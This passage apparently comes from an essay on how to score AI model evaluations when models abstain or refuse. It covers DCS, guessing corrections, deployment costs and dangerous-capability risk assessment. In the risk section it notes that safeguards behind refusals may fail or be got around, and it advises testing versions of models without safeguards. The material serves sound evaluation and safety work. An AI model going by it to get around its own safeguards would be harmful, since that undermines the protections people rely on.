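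A model can also have a positive DCS without answering any questions. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, three models had an accuracy and a net score of exactly zero. They must have preferred "I don't know" on every question, yet their DCS was about 0.03. Burns attributes the zero accuracy to a failure to follow the format, though the prompt allowed that reply. The positive DCS means that the models leaned slightly towards the right option, which strict scoring would not show.

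To calculate the DCS, an evaluator needs a fixed list of options and the model's probability for each. Text replies do not provide these, so no one could calculate the score for models A and B from their results.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

To measure what a model knows, an evaluator should get an answer to every question, either by telling the model to guess from the start or by asking again and forcing a guess when it declines. On a multiple-choice test, some of the right answers will then be luck. If the model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, subtracting a third of its errors from its correct answers estimates how many it knew on a four-option test. This gives 60 − 40/3, or about 47, for model A, and 50 for model B, provided B knew none of the answers it withheld. If the evaluator can't ask again, reporting the bounds is more honest than filling in a value for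 the missing answers.

Someone choosing a model for deployment needs to know what happens after a refusal. Suppose an error costs one unit and each refused question goes to a human expert, which costs d units. Model A's 40 errors cost 40 units, and Model B's 15 errors and 30 refusals cost 15 + 30d. A is the cheaper choice only if calling the expert costs more than about 83% as much as an error. A company that cannot estimate d can still compare the numbers of right answers, errors and refusals. It should collect them with its own prompts, because the refusal rates in Moon's experiment depended heavily on one line of text.

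When estimating a model's highest ability for a risk assessment, the more serious mistake is to underestimate it. A model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to help with it, and the safeguard that caused the refusal may fail or a user may get around it. Strict scoring therefore gives only a lower bound on ability. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Fable 5 scored 56 per cent under strict scoring, while Mythos 5 scored 94 per cent. The upper bound from Fable 5's results would have been at least 93 per cent.

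An evaluator assessing risk should separate abstentions from policy refusals before choosing which score to use. A forced guess is a reasonable test for abstentions but not for policy refusals, because the model or its filter may refuse again. To test refused tasks, the evaluator needs a version of the model without the safeguards. If none is available, the evaluator should count each blocked task as a possible success.
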